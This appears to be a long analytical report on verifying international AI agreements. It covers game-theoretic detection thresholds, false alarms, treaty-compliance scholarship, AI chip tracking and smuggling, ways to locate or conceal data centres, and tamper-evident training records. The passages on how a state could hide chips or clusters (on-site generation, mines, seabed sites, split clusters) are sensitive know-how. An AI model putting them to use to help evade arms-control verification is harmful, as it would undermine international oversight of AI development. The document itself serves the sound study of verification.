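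Unlike in the coffee shop example, following shared safety standards is burdensome even after everyone has agreed on them. A company may have a strong reason to skip a test that would delay a release by three months, but it has no reason to deviate from a common format for reporting test results, since the format is useful only if others use it too.

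## How reliable must monitoring be for an agreement to hold?

How reliable monitoring must be depends on whether it has to reassure a willing party or deter one that would rather cheat. The payoffs in RAND's one-shot model give a rough figure for each case.

### Reassuring a willing partner

When haste costs each country 2 units (c = 2), the RAND example is a coordination game. A country that holds back gets 7 if its rival holds back and 3.8 if the rival races. A country that races gets 6.2 or 5. Let p be its confidence that the rival is complying. Holding back is the better choice if

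7p + 3.8(1 − p) > 6.2p + 5(1 − p)

This simplifies to 0.8p > 1.2(1 − p), or p > 0.6, so each side has to be more than 60% confident that the other will cooperate. In general, the required confidence is the temptation to race, (0.5 − x)(A − B), divided by c. It is 30% if c is 4 and 92% if c is 1.3, so a country that is only just frightened enough to cooperate needs to be almost certain that its rival will too.

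A clean inspection report is reassuring only if the inspectors would probably have found a violation. Suppose a country is 40% confident that the other side is complying, and its inspectors never raise false alarms. A clean report raises that confidence to at least 60% if the inspectors had at least a 56% chance of detecting a violation. If the country starts at 20% confidence, the inspectors need at least an 83% chance.

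In a coordination game, a rival that has complied so far may still start racing because it distrusts the other side. Each side therefore benefits when the other side's inspectors do their job well.

### Deterring a cheat

When c = 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, so trust alone does not help. Complying yields 7. Cheating yields 7.2 if nobody notices in time, and 6 if the rival notices and both go back to racing. If the chance of timely detection is d, the expected payoff from cheating is 7.2 − 1.2d. This equals the payoff from complying when d is 0.2 ÷ 1.2, or one in six.

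The required detection rate, d, is low because a cheating government stands to gain only 0.2 and lose 1. It rises quickly as c falls, meaning that the government is less worried about the dangers of a race. The rate must be at least 1 − c ÷ temptation, which is 58% when c is 0.5 and 92% when c is 0.1. It also rises with the advantage that cheating brings. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes comparing agreements by how much each would raise the first defector's chance of winning. In the RAND example, one-sided racing cuts the honest country's chance from 50% to 30%. If it cut the chance to 10%, the temptation would double and the required detection rate would be 58% even with c = 1.

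*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar result with a different model, in which two countries pause frontier AI development and either may secretly resume. Each gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 from a successful breakout and 1 if both race. The minimum detection rate that deters cheating is (3.2 − 2.5) ÷ (3.2 − 1), or about 32%. Gan chose these payoffs for illustration, so the shared result is only that deterrence doesn't require near-certain detection.

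Monitoring that is good enough to deter a rational country can still leave its rivals unsafe. At 32%, a country that cheats anyway succeeds 68% of the time, and in the RAND example five times in six. Leaders sometimes misjudge their odds or care more about winning than their rivals suppose. A government that might not survive a rival's successful breakout would presumably want much better protection than deterring a rational opponent requires.

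The one-in-six figure also assumes that detection eliminates the cheater's lead. If a caught cheater keeps part of its lead and gets 6.6 instead of 6, detection has to succeed one time in three. The required rate rises to two in three if the cheater gets 6.9, and no detection rate is high enough if it gets 7 or more.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that a rational violator will choose the route where inspectors are least likely to catch it, so the detection rate of the whole system is roughly that of its weakest part. If inspectors would catch 90% of forbidden runs in declared data centres but only 10% of those in hidden ones, the system's detection rate is about 10%, which is too low even in the RAND example. This reasoning doesn't cover a violator that spreads small violations over several routes, which could be easier or harder to catch.

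### When one success ends the game

Countries that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating later, so Abraham and colleagues extend their model to many rounds. In each round, there is a probability n that AGI doesn't arrive. If it doesn't, both countries collect some return from ordinary AI progress and play again. Under a "grim trigger" strategy, both hold back until one of them races, and then both race in every later round.

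Repetition normally makes cooperation easier, at least when nobody knows which round will be the last. If both sides know, they cheat in the last round because they can't be punished afterward. The round before it then has no future cooperation to protect, so they cheat in that one too, and so on back to the first round. AGI creates a related problem even though its date is unknown, because a side that cheats and reaches AGI first has won before any punishment can start.

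Leave the ordinary returns aside for a moment and take c = 1. A round of cheating gains a country 0.2 if AGI arrives in that round. If AGI doesn't arrive and the rival notices, the cheat loses 1, because both get 6 instead of 7 from then on. Let d now be the chance that the rival notices within the round. Cheating doesn't pay if

n × d × 1 ≥ (1 − n) × 0.2

| Chance that AGI arrives in a round | Detection needed per round |
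|---|---|
| 5% | 1% |
| 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 80% | 80% |
| above 83% | impossible |

Grim trigger is thus very effective while AGI is far away and nearly useless when it is close. Abraham and colleagues assume that the rival always notices after one round. Their full condition for cooperation is

c + n/(1 − n) × (G − H) > (1 − n)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + n(L − H)

Here G is a country's ordinary return per round when both hold back, H its return when both race, and L its return when it races alone. As an invented example, let c = 1, G − H = 0.1 and L − H = 0.5. If n is 0.95, the left side is 2.9 and the right side is about 0.54, so cooperation is secure. At n = 0.5 the two sides are 1.1 and 0.85, and cooperation still holds. At n = 0.2 they are about 1.03 and 1.06, and cooperation fails.

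The model probably overstates how well grim trigger works, because n is the same whether or not the countries race, so racing affects who wins but not how soon. If racing also brought AGI closer, a country that cheated would leave its rival fewer rounds to respond.

The threat is believable, at least in the sense that a country whose rival is racing gets 6 by racing too and only 4.8 by waiting. A threat to race forever is harder to believe, because after a few rounds of racing both countries would do better to forgive each other and return to payoffs of 7. A country that expects to be forgiven has less to fear from cheating.

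### Warning in time

Breakout time is how long a violator needs, after it starts cheating, to gain the advantage it seeks. Within that time, the other side has to detect the violation, attribute it to the right party and respond. Attribution may be slow if a government blames a company that acted without its knowledge, or if the chips belong to foreigners. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists attribution, ambiguous findings and enforcement among the challenges for any system that verifies AI agreements, though it describes them as potentially manageable.

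The training run itself sets a minimum breakout time. At 40% utilisation, a hidden cluster of H100s would need this long:

| Secret run | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2.9 days | 7 hours |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 29 days | 2.9 days |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 290 days | 29 days |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 7.9 years | 290 days |

Suppose attribution takes 30 days and the response another 60. Alone violator's 10²⁶ FLOP training run would take about 290 days on 10,000 chips, so the other side would have about 200 days to discover it. On 100,000 chips the run would take 29 days, so even discovery on the first day would come too late to stop it.

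In the first case, if discovery is equally likely on any day, the chance of it happening within w days is 1 − e^(−w/T), where T is the average time to discovery. For a one-in-six chance of discovery within 200 days, T can be as long as three years, but for a 90% chance in the same period, T must be 87 days or less. Monitoring that is good enough to deter the cheater in the RAND example would therefore be far too slow for a government that wanted to stop most attempts.

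Training is only part of a breakout. A violator with no spare chips must first acquire them, house them and supply them with power, all of which takes time and may leave traces. After training, it must still turn the model into a military or economic advantage. A hundred thousand H100s finish training faster than ten thousand, but they draw about 100 megawatts instead of 10, which makes them easier for outsiders to find before training starts. Warning time would probably be shortest if a state expelled inspectors and switched a large declared data centre to forbidden training. Other states would know at once that something was wrong, but they might have only days or weeks to act.

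Breakout time can also shrink while everyone complies. Gan models a pause in which the second-placed country is six months behind the leader and both keep adding computing power. If the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it resumes after a year, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7. Monitors who take ten months to find a breakout are fast enough at the beginning but too slow a year later. As breakout time shrinks, the monitoring needed for deterrence becomes more expensive. After about 19 months in this example, it costs more than either country gains from cooperating. The 19-month figure depends on invented payoffs and costs, so the trend is more informative than the exact date.

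In the example, even if the follower overtakes the halted leader, the leader still reaches the most advanced level first after the 36-month pause ends, because it does research much faster. Gan acknowledges that the breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. If only reaching the most advanced level first matters, the follower gains much less by cheating, so less deterrence is needed.

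### What false alarms do to trust

Gan assumes that every reported violation is real. In a coordination game, a false alarm can end an agreement that nobody wanted to break.

Suppose a rival is complying in 90 of 100 inspections and cheating in the other 10. The inspectors catch 9 of the 10 violations but also wrongly flag 9 of the 90 honest cases. Half of their 18 alarms are false, so after an alarm a country should be 50% confident that its rival is complying. This is below the 60% it needs when c = 2, so it races. An honest rival sees this and races too, which the accuser will probably take as proof that the alarm was right.

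A second check can bring confidence back up to 90% if it has the same error rates, makes its mistakes independently of the first and finds nothing. Independence is hard to achieve, since the same aluminium smelter may cause errors in two methods that both rely on power readings. The second check also uses up part of the breakout time. A government with 290 days to spare can investigate before it reacts, but one with 29 may have to choose between acting on weak evidence and acting too late.

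False alarms also accumulate. If monitors wrongly flag an honest party in 2% of months, that party has a 48% chance (0.98³⁶) of getting through three years without a false alarm. If any alarm permanently ended cooperation (a "grim trigger" strategy), the agreement would more likely than not collapse within those three years, even if everyone kept it. Milder or temporary punishments avoid this but deter less.

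False alarms also weaken deterrence because they make complying less rewarding. If an honest country faces a probability f of being wrongly accused and pushed into a race, complying in the c = 1 example is worth 7 − f. The probability of detecting cheating must then be at least (0.2 + f) ÷ 1.2. A 10% false-alarm rate raises this minimum from 17% to 25%. Making monitors more sensitive can therefore backfire if it raises the false-alarm rate faster than the detection rate.

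### What high compliance can hide

Political scientists have argued for decades about how much enforcement treaties need. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly every agreement involves both a coordination game and a prisoner's dilemma, so he objects to classifying problems as one or the other. States first bargain over which of several acceptable deals to adopt, then are tempted to break the one they chose.

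In the second stage, a deal is enforceable by grim trigger for a given state if

r × Δ ≤ ln((a + k) ÷ (a − z))

Δ is the detection lag, including the time it takes to respond, and r is the rate at which the state discounts the future. Each year, the state gets z from the deal, a from cheating unnoticed, and loses k if both sides defect. If a = 2, k = 1, z = 0.5 and r = 0.1, the longest lag at which the agreement holds is almost seven years. If there is also a 50% chance each year that the agreement becomes irrelevant, r rises to about 0.8 and the lag has to be under eleven months. A state that benefits less from the deal needs closer monitoring. With z = 0.2 and r back at 0.1, the longest tolerable lag is about five years.

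When states expect to deal with each other for a long time, agreements are easier to enforce, but Fearon shows that they can also be harder to negotiate. If a deal will last for decades, each side has more reason to hold out for better terms. Good monitoring could therefore remove one obstacle to a compute limit and still leave the United States and China deadlocked over where to set it.

Because bargaining comes before enforcement, there is also a selection effect. States that expect a deal to be unenforceable have little reason to negotiate seriously, so they either don't negotiate or sign something vague. In the 1950s, when the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections, arms-control talks were mostly for show. Serious agreement came in 1963 with a ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which each side could detect for itself. Satellite reconnaissance later made bargaining over missiles possible,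 and the main difficulty became which missiles to count. Fearon doubts that monitoring was the biggest obstacle even in the 1950s, since some American officials thought they could outlast the Soviet Union in an arms race and get better terms.

*Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) applies the same suspicion to treaties that states did sign. Other scholars had observed that states usually keep their treaties with little threat of punishment, and concluded that violations mostly come from unclear wording or a lack of capacity. Downs and colleagues compare this reasoning to judging school orchestras by their wrong notes. An orchestra that rehearses less may make no more mistakes than before if it has switched to easier music. States likewise choose treaties they expect to keep.

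They call the missing variable the depth of cooperation, meaning how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done anyway. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and a threat to abandon the deal for two periods is enough to support a 5% cut. Deeper cuts need longer punishments, and even a permanent return to high tariffs can't support a cut of more than about 37%.

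Arms control history gives this view some support. The interim SALT agreement of 1972 froze the number of land-based missile launchers roughly where it already stood, and SALT II would have allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50–70%. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was more demanding, and violations were greater: one Japanese cruiser was 20% over its announced size, and two American aircraft carriers weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations and did little about those it suspected, partly because of domestic politics. However, treaties around the end of the Cold War made deep cuts with little provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to know what would have happened without the treaties.

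A perfect record under a ban on AI training runs above 10²⁷ FLOP would mean little if nobody had planned such a run. It wouldn't show that the same inspectors could enforce a ban on runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The naval example is also a warning about what happens after a violation is detected. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the response open, but it largely determines whether detection deters anyone.

### Can an agreement work without verification?

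An agreement on a common format for test reports needs very little checking, and so does a pause by states that fear catastrophe enough to pause alone. The harder question is whether rivals that want to win could restrain themselves without seeing what the other is doing.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) suggests that they sometimes could. In its model, a leader and a laggard research AI over many periods. Discoveries come at random, any of them may turn out to be transformative AI, and new technology sometimes causes accidents that hurt both sides. The leader offers to share an older discovery each time it makes a new one, keeping the gap between them the same, if the laggard stops its own research. If either breaks the deal, they race.

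When the leader shares its technology in return for the laggard stopping, the laggard gets a growing stock of technology without paying for research, and the leader removes a competitor and a source of accidents. Sharing can work where payments fail because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. If the leader only paid the laggard to stop, the gap would grow until the laggard was no longer a threat and the leader had no reason to keep paying.

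However, the deal works only if the gap between the leader and the laggard is neither too small nor too large. In one numerical example, the laggard must be exactly two discoveries behind. If it is one behind, it prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning. If it is three behind, the leader stops sharing because it would probably win anyway.

Stafford and Trager then remove monitoring from one side at a time. First they let the laggard research in secret. The laggard may still comply if transformative AI is a long way off or if accidents are likely or damaging, because secret research costs money, risks an accident that would expose it, and adds little to what the leader already shares. Next they hide the leader's discoveries from the laggard. The leader then shares one discovery at fixed intervals instead of after each success. This can also work for some parameter values, but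 a run of bad luck may leave the leader with nothing to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

This is a counterexample to the claim that rivals can never cooperate without monitoring, but it gives much less support to the idea that a mutual compute limit could hold without it. Neither version hides both sides' actions at once, and some information always gets through, because accidents expose secret research and the laggard can see whether the promised technology has arrived. A secret training run might produce no such signal. The deal also restrains only the laggard, while the leader builds transformative AI. A state that expects this to give its rival lasting dominance would agree only if promised a very generous share of the technology.

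Stafford and Trager themselves expect that some ability to detect large-scale cheating will often be necessary in practice. Their historical model is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which offers civilian nuclear technology to states that give up nuclear weapons and requires those states to accept inspections.

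## Could inspectors account for all the AI chips?

Inspectors can check only the chips they know about, so a state that means to cheat will try to hide some. Koopmanschap and Barten start from the principle that any place with enough computing capacity to break an agreement must be under outside control. Inspectors therefore have to track new chips from the factory to a monitored data centre and find the chips that companies bought before the agreement began. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus less on either task than on monitoring the use of declared chips.

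If every new chip goes onto the list, inspectors need to search for old, unlisted chips only once, at the start, and a secret site can't replace its chips as they age or fail. Otherwise, inspectors have to keep searching for new chips that were left off the list.

### From the factory to the data centre

Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon. TSMC makes nearly all advanced processors and dominates the packaging step that joins a processor to its memory. Three firms, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) counts fewer than 20 factories that produce cutting-edge AI chips.

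Inspectors could compare records from different points in this chain. If the memory makers had sold enough memory for a million chips and TSMC reported packaging 900,000, inspectors would need an explanation for the difference. Koopmanschap and Barten propose that inspectors follow each chip through production, testing, packaging and installation. Governments would refuse transfers to unmonitored places by default and stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. As a last resort, they could halt production everywhere, since there are so few factories.

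Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could secretly build a factory for frontier chips today, because such factories are too large and complex. A secret factory would be more realistic if weaker chips were enough to violate an agreement, but it would still be easier to spot than the data centres it supplied.

The supply chain is harder to use for verifying an agreement between the United States and China than for enforcing one country's export controls. American officials can learn a lot about Nvidia's output, but Chinese officials would have to take their word or get inspectors into the factories. American officials would face the same choice with Huawei's Ascend chips. Koopmanschap and Barten do not explain how each country would check that the other was enforcing the rules at home.

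### Registers and location checks

The simplest way to keep track of chips after delivery is a register. In Scher and Thiergart's version, each country reports how many AI chips it has, where they are and who owns them, and owners update the entry whenever they sell or move one. Inspectors then visit to check a random sample of chips against the register. Scher and Thiergart think a register could be ready in less than a year, though owners would have to enter millions of existing chips. As far as Scher and Thiergart know, nobody has tracked those chips centrally.

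Inspectors can check a random sample of the registered chips instead of counting them all. If 1% of the chips are missing, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip, whether the register lists a hundred thousand chips or ten million. If only 0.1% are missing, inspectors would have to check about 3,000 for the same chance of finding one. In a register of a million chips, 0.1% is 1,000 chips, which is enough to finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in a month.

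The weak point is the time between visits, when an owner could take chips out and bring them back. Scher and Thiergart suggest cameras, guarded exits, and gathering the chips into fewer buildings so that there is less to guard. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that a declared data centre could also contain a hidden room, which inspectors would have to look for during construction.

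Chips can also help to prove where they are. Servers in known places send the chip a message and time the reply, which the chip signs with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away. An owner can make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look nearer.

Hoefer (2025), in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, objects that owners can route such messages through proxy servers. But a proxy adds delay, so it helps a smuggler only if it can sign in the chip's place, which requires someone to have extracted the chip's key. Scher and Thiergart consider key extraction the main danger. They weren't sure how well Nvidia's H100 protects its key, and in November 2024 they thought that chips able to withstand attacks by a major power were at least two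 years away.

### What smuggling shows

American export controls are the closest existing test of whether chips can be tracked, because the United States has tried for years to keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Kellerman's *This Chip will Self-Destruct* cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. That would be about 10% of the country's training capacity, and higher estimates reach 40%. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that American prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips worth billions of dollars. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that a senator's office cited at least eight smuggling networks with deals above $100 million each.

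The 140,000 diverted chips are a large number for an arms-control inspector. If each matched an H100 and all were in one building, they could finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in three weeks. Nvidia calls the diverted volume insignificant compared with the capacity China already has, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). That may be fair commercially, since the chips are less than 1% of the world's stock.

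Fewer chips might go missing under a treaty than under export controls. China never agreed to the American rules, so its officials had no duty to stop the chips at the border. A state that signed a treaty would have to let inspectors in. But a government that signed and then cheated would be far more capable of hiding chips than a smuggling ring.

The United States is now close to requiring location checks. Under the Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in May 2025, exporters could track chips through inspections, company statements or timed signals. In March 2026, an industry association that includes Nvidia called the requirement "potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing,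 that they could track the chips. Infobae adds that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, found in September that timed signals would be the cheapest of the three.

On 30 November Nvidia announced that companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds", must install its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software helps to establish where chips are and already covers more than 100,000 of them. Nvidia also plans to inspect customers' sites after delivery but hasn't said what happens to a customer that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. On 3 December the last of the congressional leaders who had to approve the Chip Security Act agreed to attach it to the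 annual defence bill (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*). Congress has yet to pass that bill.

There is therefore little doubt now that chips can be tracked. It is still unclear whether tracking would work against a government, because Nvidia designed its tool to catch smugglers, and a government could open chips in a laboratory. Location checks also can't disable a chip that turns up in the wrong place. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year requiring each chip to verify a licence before going online.

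Knowing a chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, either. Hoefer says a chip in Singapore might serve an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Some Chinese companies rent Nvidia chips in foreign data centres instead of buying them, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. In November the US Commerce Department said it would restrict shipments to Southeast Asian countries where this happens.

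### How many chips have known owners and locations?

Even without a register, 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten count worldwide have a known owner. They attribute 1.12 million of the others to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Identified sites house only about 15% of the total. They expect that more work could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million chips, leaving around a million unaccounted for, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

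These figures are based on *AI Chip Owners*, a tracker from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI development. Epoch AI starts from chip makers' sales and estimates how many chips each buyer owns using company statements, press reports and analysts' estimates. Nobody has checked serial numbers, so the ownership figures are less reliable than a register's would be. The Chinese total leaves out smuggled chips, and the tracker leaves out the relatively few chips that Epoch AI says Meta and Microsoft design for themselves.

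The limit of a million is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that no known owner is hiding anything. A government that wanted a secret cluster could take chips from a cooperative company without changing the sales records. The count is also too imprecise to rule out smaller clusters. To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips by bookkeeping alone, inspectors would need a total accurate to within 0.5%. Ruling out one of 10,000 would require accuracy to within 0.05%, and a state could hide that many chips by reporting working ones as broken.

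Ownership of AI chips is at least highly concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* reported that Google alone had about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022. Inspectors could account for most of the world's AI chips by auditing these five American companies, though this would reassure China more than the United States.

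The 15% figure for location is out of date. It apparently comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, which put about 2.5 million H100-equivalents in 13 large American sites when the world total was roughly 15 million. The same chips would be only 12% of 20.2 million. But Epoch AI's *AI data centers* database, updated on 23 November 2026, now covers 96 sites, with room for 15.1 gigawatts of computing equipment.

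The five sites with the most compute hold about 4.4 million H100-equivalents, by Epoch AI's figures. Four of the five have published power figures, and they average slightly more than one H100-equivalent per kilowatt. At that rate, all 96 sites would hold around 16 million, or fewer if the smaller ones use older chips. The world's stock has grown since it was put at 20.2 million, so dividing by that number would overstate the sites' share. Earlier in 2026, Epoch described its coverage as a minority of the total.

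This is impressive work, but it's a poor test of whether anyone could find a site that its owner wanted to hide. Epoch AI gets its leads largely from company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then uses satellite images and permits to measure what is there. American inspectors would be most interested in Chinese sites, but at one point only three of the 86 sites in the database were Chinese, as Globaia's *The Build-out* points out, because open sources on China are so thin.

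### How small a site can outsiders find?

Koopmanschap and Barten look for the size at which each method of finding a data centre stops working. The table also shows how long a site of each size would take to complete a forbidden training run at 40% utilisation.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW or more | Very large cooling plant | 7 hours | 29 days |
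| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | 2.9 days | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital | 29 days | 7.9 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 290 days | 79 years |

Inspectors can spot large sites by their cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres, but its chips give off so much heat that it needs cooling equipment normally found on much bigger buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A small building with a row of cooling towers therefore stands out in a satellite image.

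A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the same kind of cooling equipment as hotels and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits into a 12-metre container, with air conditioning like that on 43% of American commercial buildings. This is consistent with the results of Clymer's satellite classifier, which missed only the sites below 10 MW, including a small university cluster. Drones and aircraft take sharper pictures, but these also show only the outside of the building.

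Power records become less useful as data centres get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, although this is probably an undercount. Inspectors could visit that many one by one. The estimate for sites above 0.1 MW is 10,000 to 30,000, and these are harder to identify from power records because millions of ordinary businesses have similar loads.

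Intelligence services could also intercept network traffic, but the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building, and a careful operator can disconnect the site from the internet. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions might confirm that an underground site is running if someone can place them nearby, but they cannot be used to search a whole country. Sales records, building permits and human sources could lead to sites of any size, although a smaller site has fewer suppliers and staff and leaves fewer traces.

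A lower threshold therefore requires inspectors to detect smaller sites. Under a ban at 10²⁶ FLOP, a violator with fewer than 10,000 chips in one place would need more than 290 days to reach the limit, and outsiders have a decent chance of detecting anything larger. Under the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP that Scher and colleagues propose, a container of 100 chips could break the limit in under ten months. Better algorithms would make small sites even more dangerous.

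### Whose consent do these methods need?

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, sort ten methods by who would have to agree to them.

| Category | Who must agree | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| National technical means | Nobody on the suspected side | Satellite and aerial images, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence, whistleblowers |
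| Access-dependent | The suspected state | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers |
| Hardware-dependent | States with major chip makers | Location tracking, automatic reports of forbidden use |

The boundaries between the categories are less firm than they appear in the table. Wasil and colleagues put energy monitoring in the first category because a state can get another country's power grid records through espionage. Koopmanschap and Barten, however, assume that the power company has to cooperate. They also point out that aircraft need permission to enter a country's airspace, which a state with something to hide can refuse. Of these three methods, only satellites clearly need no permission, and even they work better if the parties promise not to interfere with them, as the United States and Russia did under the START nuclear treaties.

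Financial and trade records are useful mainly for chips that cross a border. Wasil and colleagues compare their use with Blue Lantern, an American programme in which officials check the buyers of exported weapons before and after shipment. A violator can use shell companies, older chips or domestically made chips, so inspectors would learn little from customs data about a Chinese site full of Huawei processors.

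Tracking built into chips has a similar gap, because it would cover Chinese chips only if China agreed. The United States can require tracking on Nvidia's exports without China's agreement, and the Chip Security Act would do roughly that.

Methods from the first two categories work best together. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, uses satellite images to decide where to send its inspectors. An AI agreement could work the same way if it gave inspectors the right to enter suspicious undeclared buildings. Without that right, inspectors could notice a building with odd cooling equipment but couldn't go inside to check for AI chips.

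### Sites that someone means to hide

The detection sizes above apply when the owner isn't trying to hide anything. Koopmanschap and Barten rate satellites, aircraft and power records as only partly effective against active concealment at 100,000 H100-equivalents, and as ineffective at 10,000. An operator can generate electricity on site so that the power company's records show no unusual customer. On-site generation will look less suspicious if ordinary data centres start using it too, which American policy may encourage. Wasil and colleagues mention that operators could also build underground or inside power plants, or pump heat into a large body of water.

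*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) studies an extreme case, a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It estimates that the cluster would draw 150 to 200 MW, which is more than the table's minimum because the estimate includes servers and network equipment. Undersea cables can carry that much power, and seawater is a good coolant. At a depth of 35 metres, a moderate current would spread the heat so thinly that satellites couldn't distinguish it from natural variation.

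Listening for the site would be a little easier. Its transformers would hum at a steady pitch, but a sensor would have to be within about 5 to 20 km to detect it, which usually means inside the other country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same pitch, so someone would still have to confirm the source with sonar.

Repairs are the main obstacle to hiding a cluster on the seabed. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the cluster suffered 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Fixing a fault often requires someone to unplug a part by hand. Installing the cluster would also be conspicuous, because only 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay the necessary power cables, and other states can track them. Teague and colleagues conclude that a seabed site is possible for a rich state but much harder than hiding a cluster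 on land.

Secret data centres on land are more worrying than underwater ones. An old mine gives technicians easy access to the machines, and the builders can pass off the digging as mining. Using an ordinary industrial building is simpler still, since chips can arrive in normal deliveries and staff can come and go without raising suspicion. Teague and colleagues think land-based sites may be easier to detect than an underwater one once they are running, but much easier to build unnoticed.

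A state could also divide its chips among several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that clusters of around 5,000 chips might work together on one large training run. They think searching for data centres might be effective if only sites above 50,000 chips matter, but otherwise they would rely mainly on tracking chips from the factory. Tracking would do little to account for chips that a state hid before the agreement started. Roughly a million chips are unaccounted for and there are several plausible ways to disguise a building, so nobody can rule out a hidden site of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips.

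It is much less clear how likely inspectors would be to find a hidden site. Teague and colleagues give no overall probability, and Koopmanschap and Barten say it depends on what intelligence agencies can do, which is hard to judge from public information. If, purely for illustration, three independent methods each had a 30% chance of finding the site within 200 days, together they would have a 66% chance. That is enough to deter the cheater in the RAND example but well short of the 90% that a more nervous government might want. Reaching 90% would take seven such methods. These figures assume the methods are independent, but a data centre in a working factory with its own generators might evade both satellites and checks of power records.

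A search that finds nothing is still evidence against a hidden site. If a government initially thought there was a 20% chance that its rival had one, finding nothing with those three methods would lower its estimate to about 8%.

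## How could a declared data centre prove that it kept to a training limit?

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to find out what the chips were used for. Suppose a company declares a data centre with 100,000 H100s under Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, which bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. The company reports one permitted run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP this month and says the chips ran a chatbot the rest of the time.

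Over 30 days, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours. At 40% utilisation, the permitted run takes about 350,000 of them, and a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 700,000, or 1% of the total. The inspectors have to confirm that the reported run matched its description and that the other 99.5% of the chip-hours didn't include a forbidden run.

### Records that the operator can't rewrite

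*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out a scheme that later proposals build on. First, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) pauses the work at random moments and saves a snapshot of the model weights in the chip's memory to the operator's own storage. A large model is spread across many chips, so each snapshot contains only a slice of it.

The firmware then computes a hash of the slice, a short string that anyone with the same data can recompute but nobody can feasibly produce from different data. The chip stores the hash or sends it to a server that the inspectors trust. The snapshots happen at random times because an operator who knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand.

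The operator also keeps a transcript of each training run, containing the code and settings, the random seed, the training data in the order it was used, and checkpoints, which are complete copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. At first the inspectors receive only hashes of the transcript, which keep its contents secret but stop the operator from changing it later without being detected. Small runs need transcripts too, because a slice of weights from a small run looks much like one from a large run.

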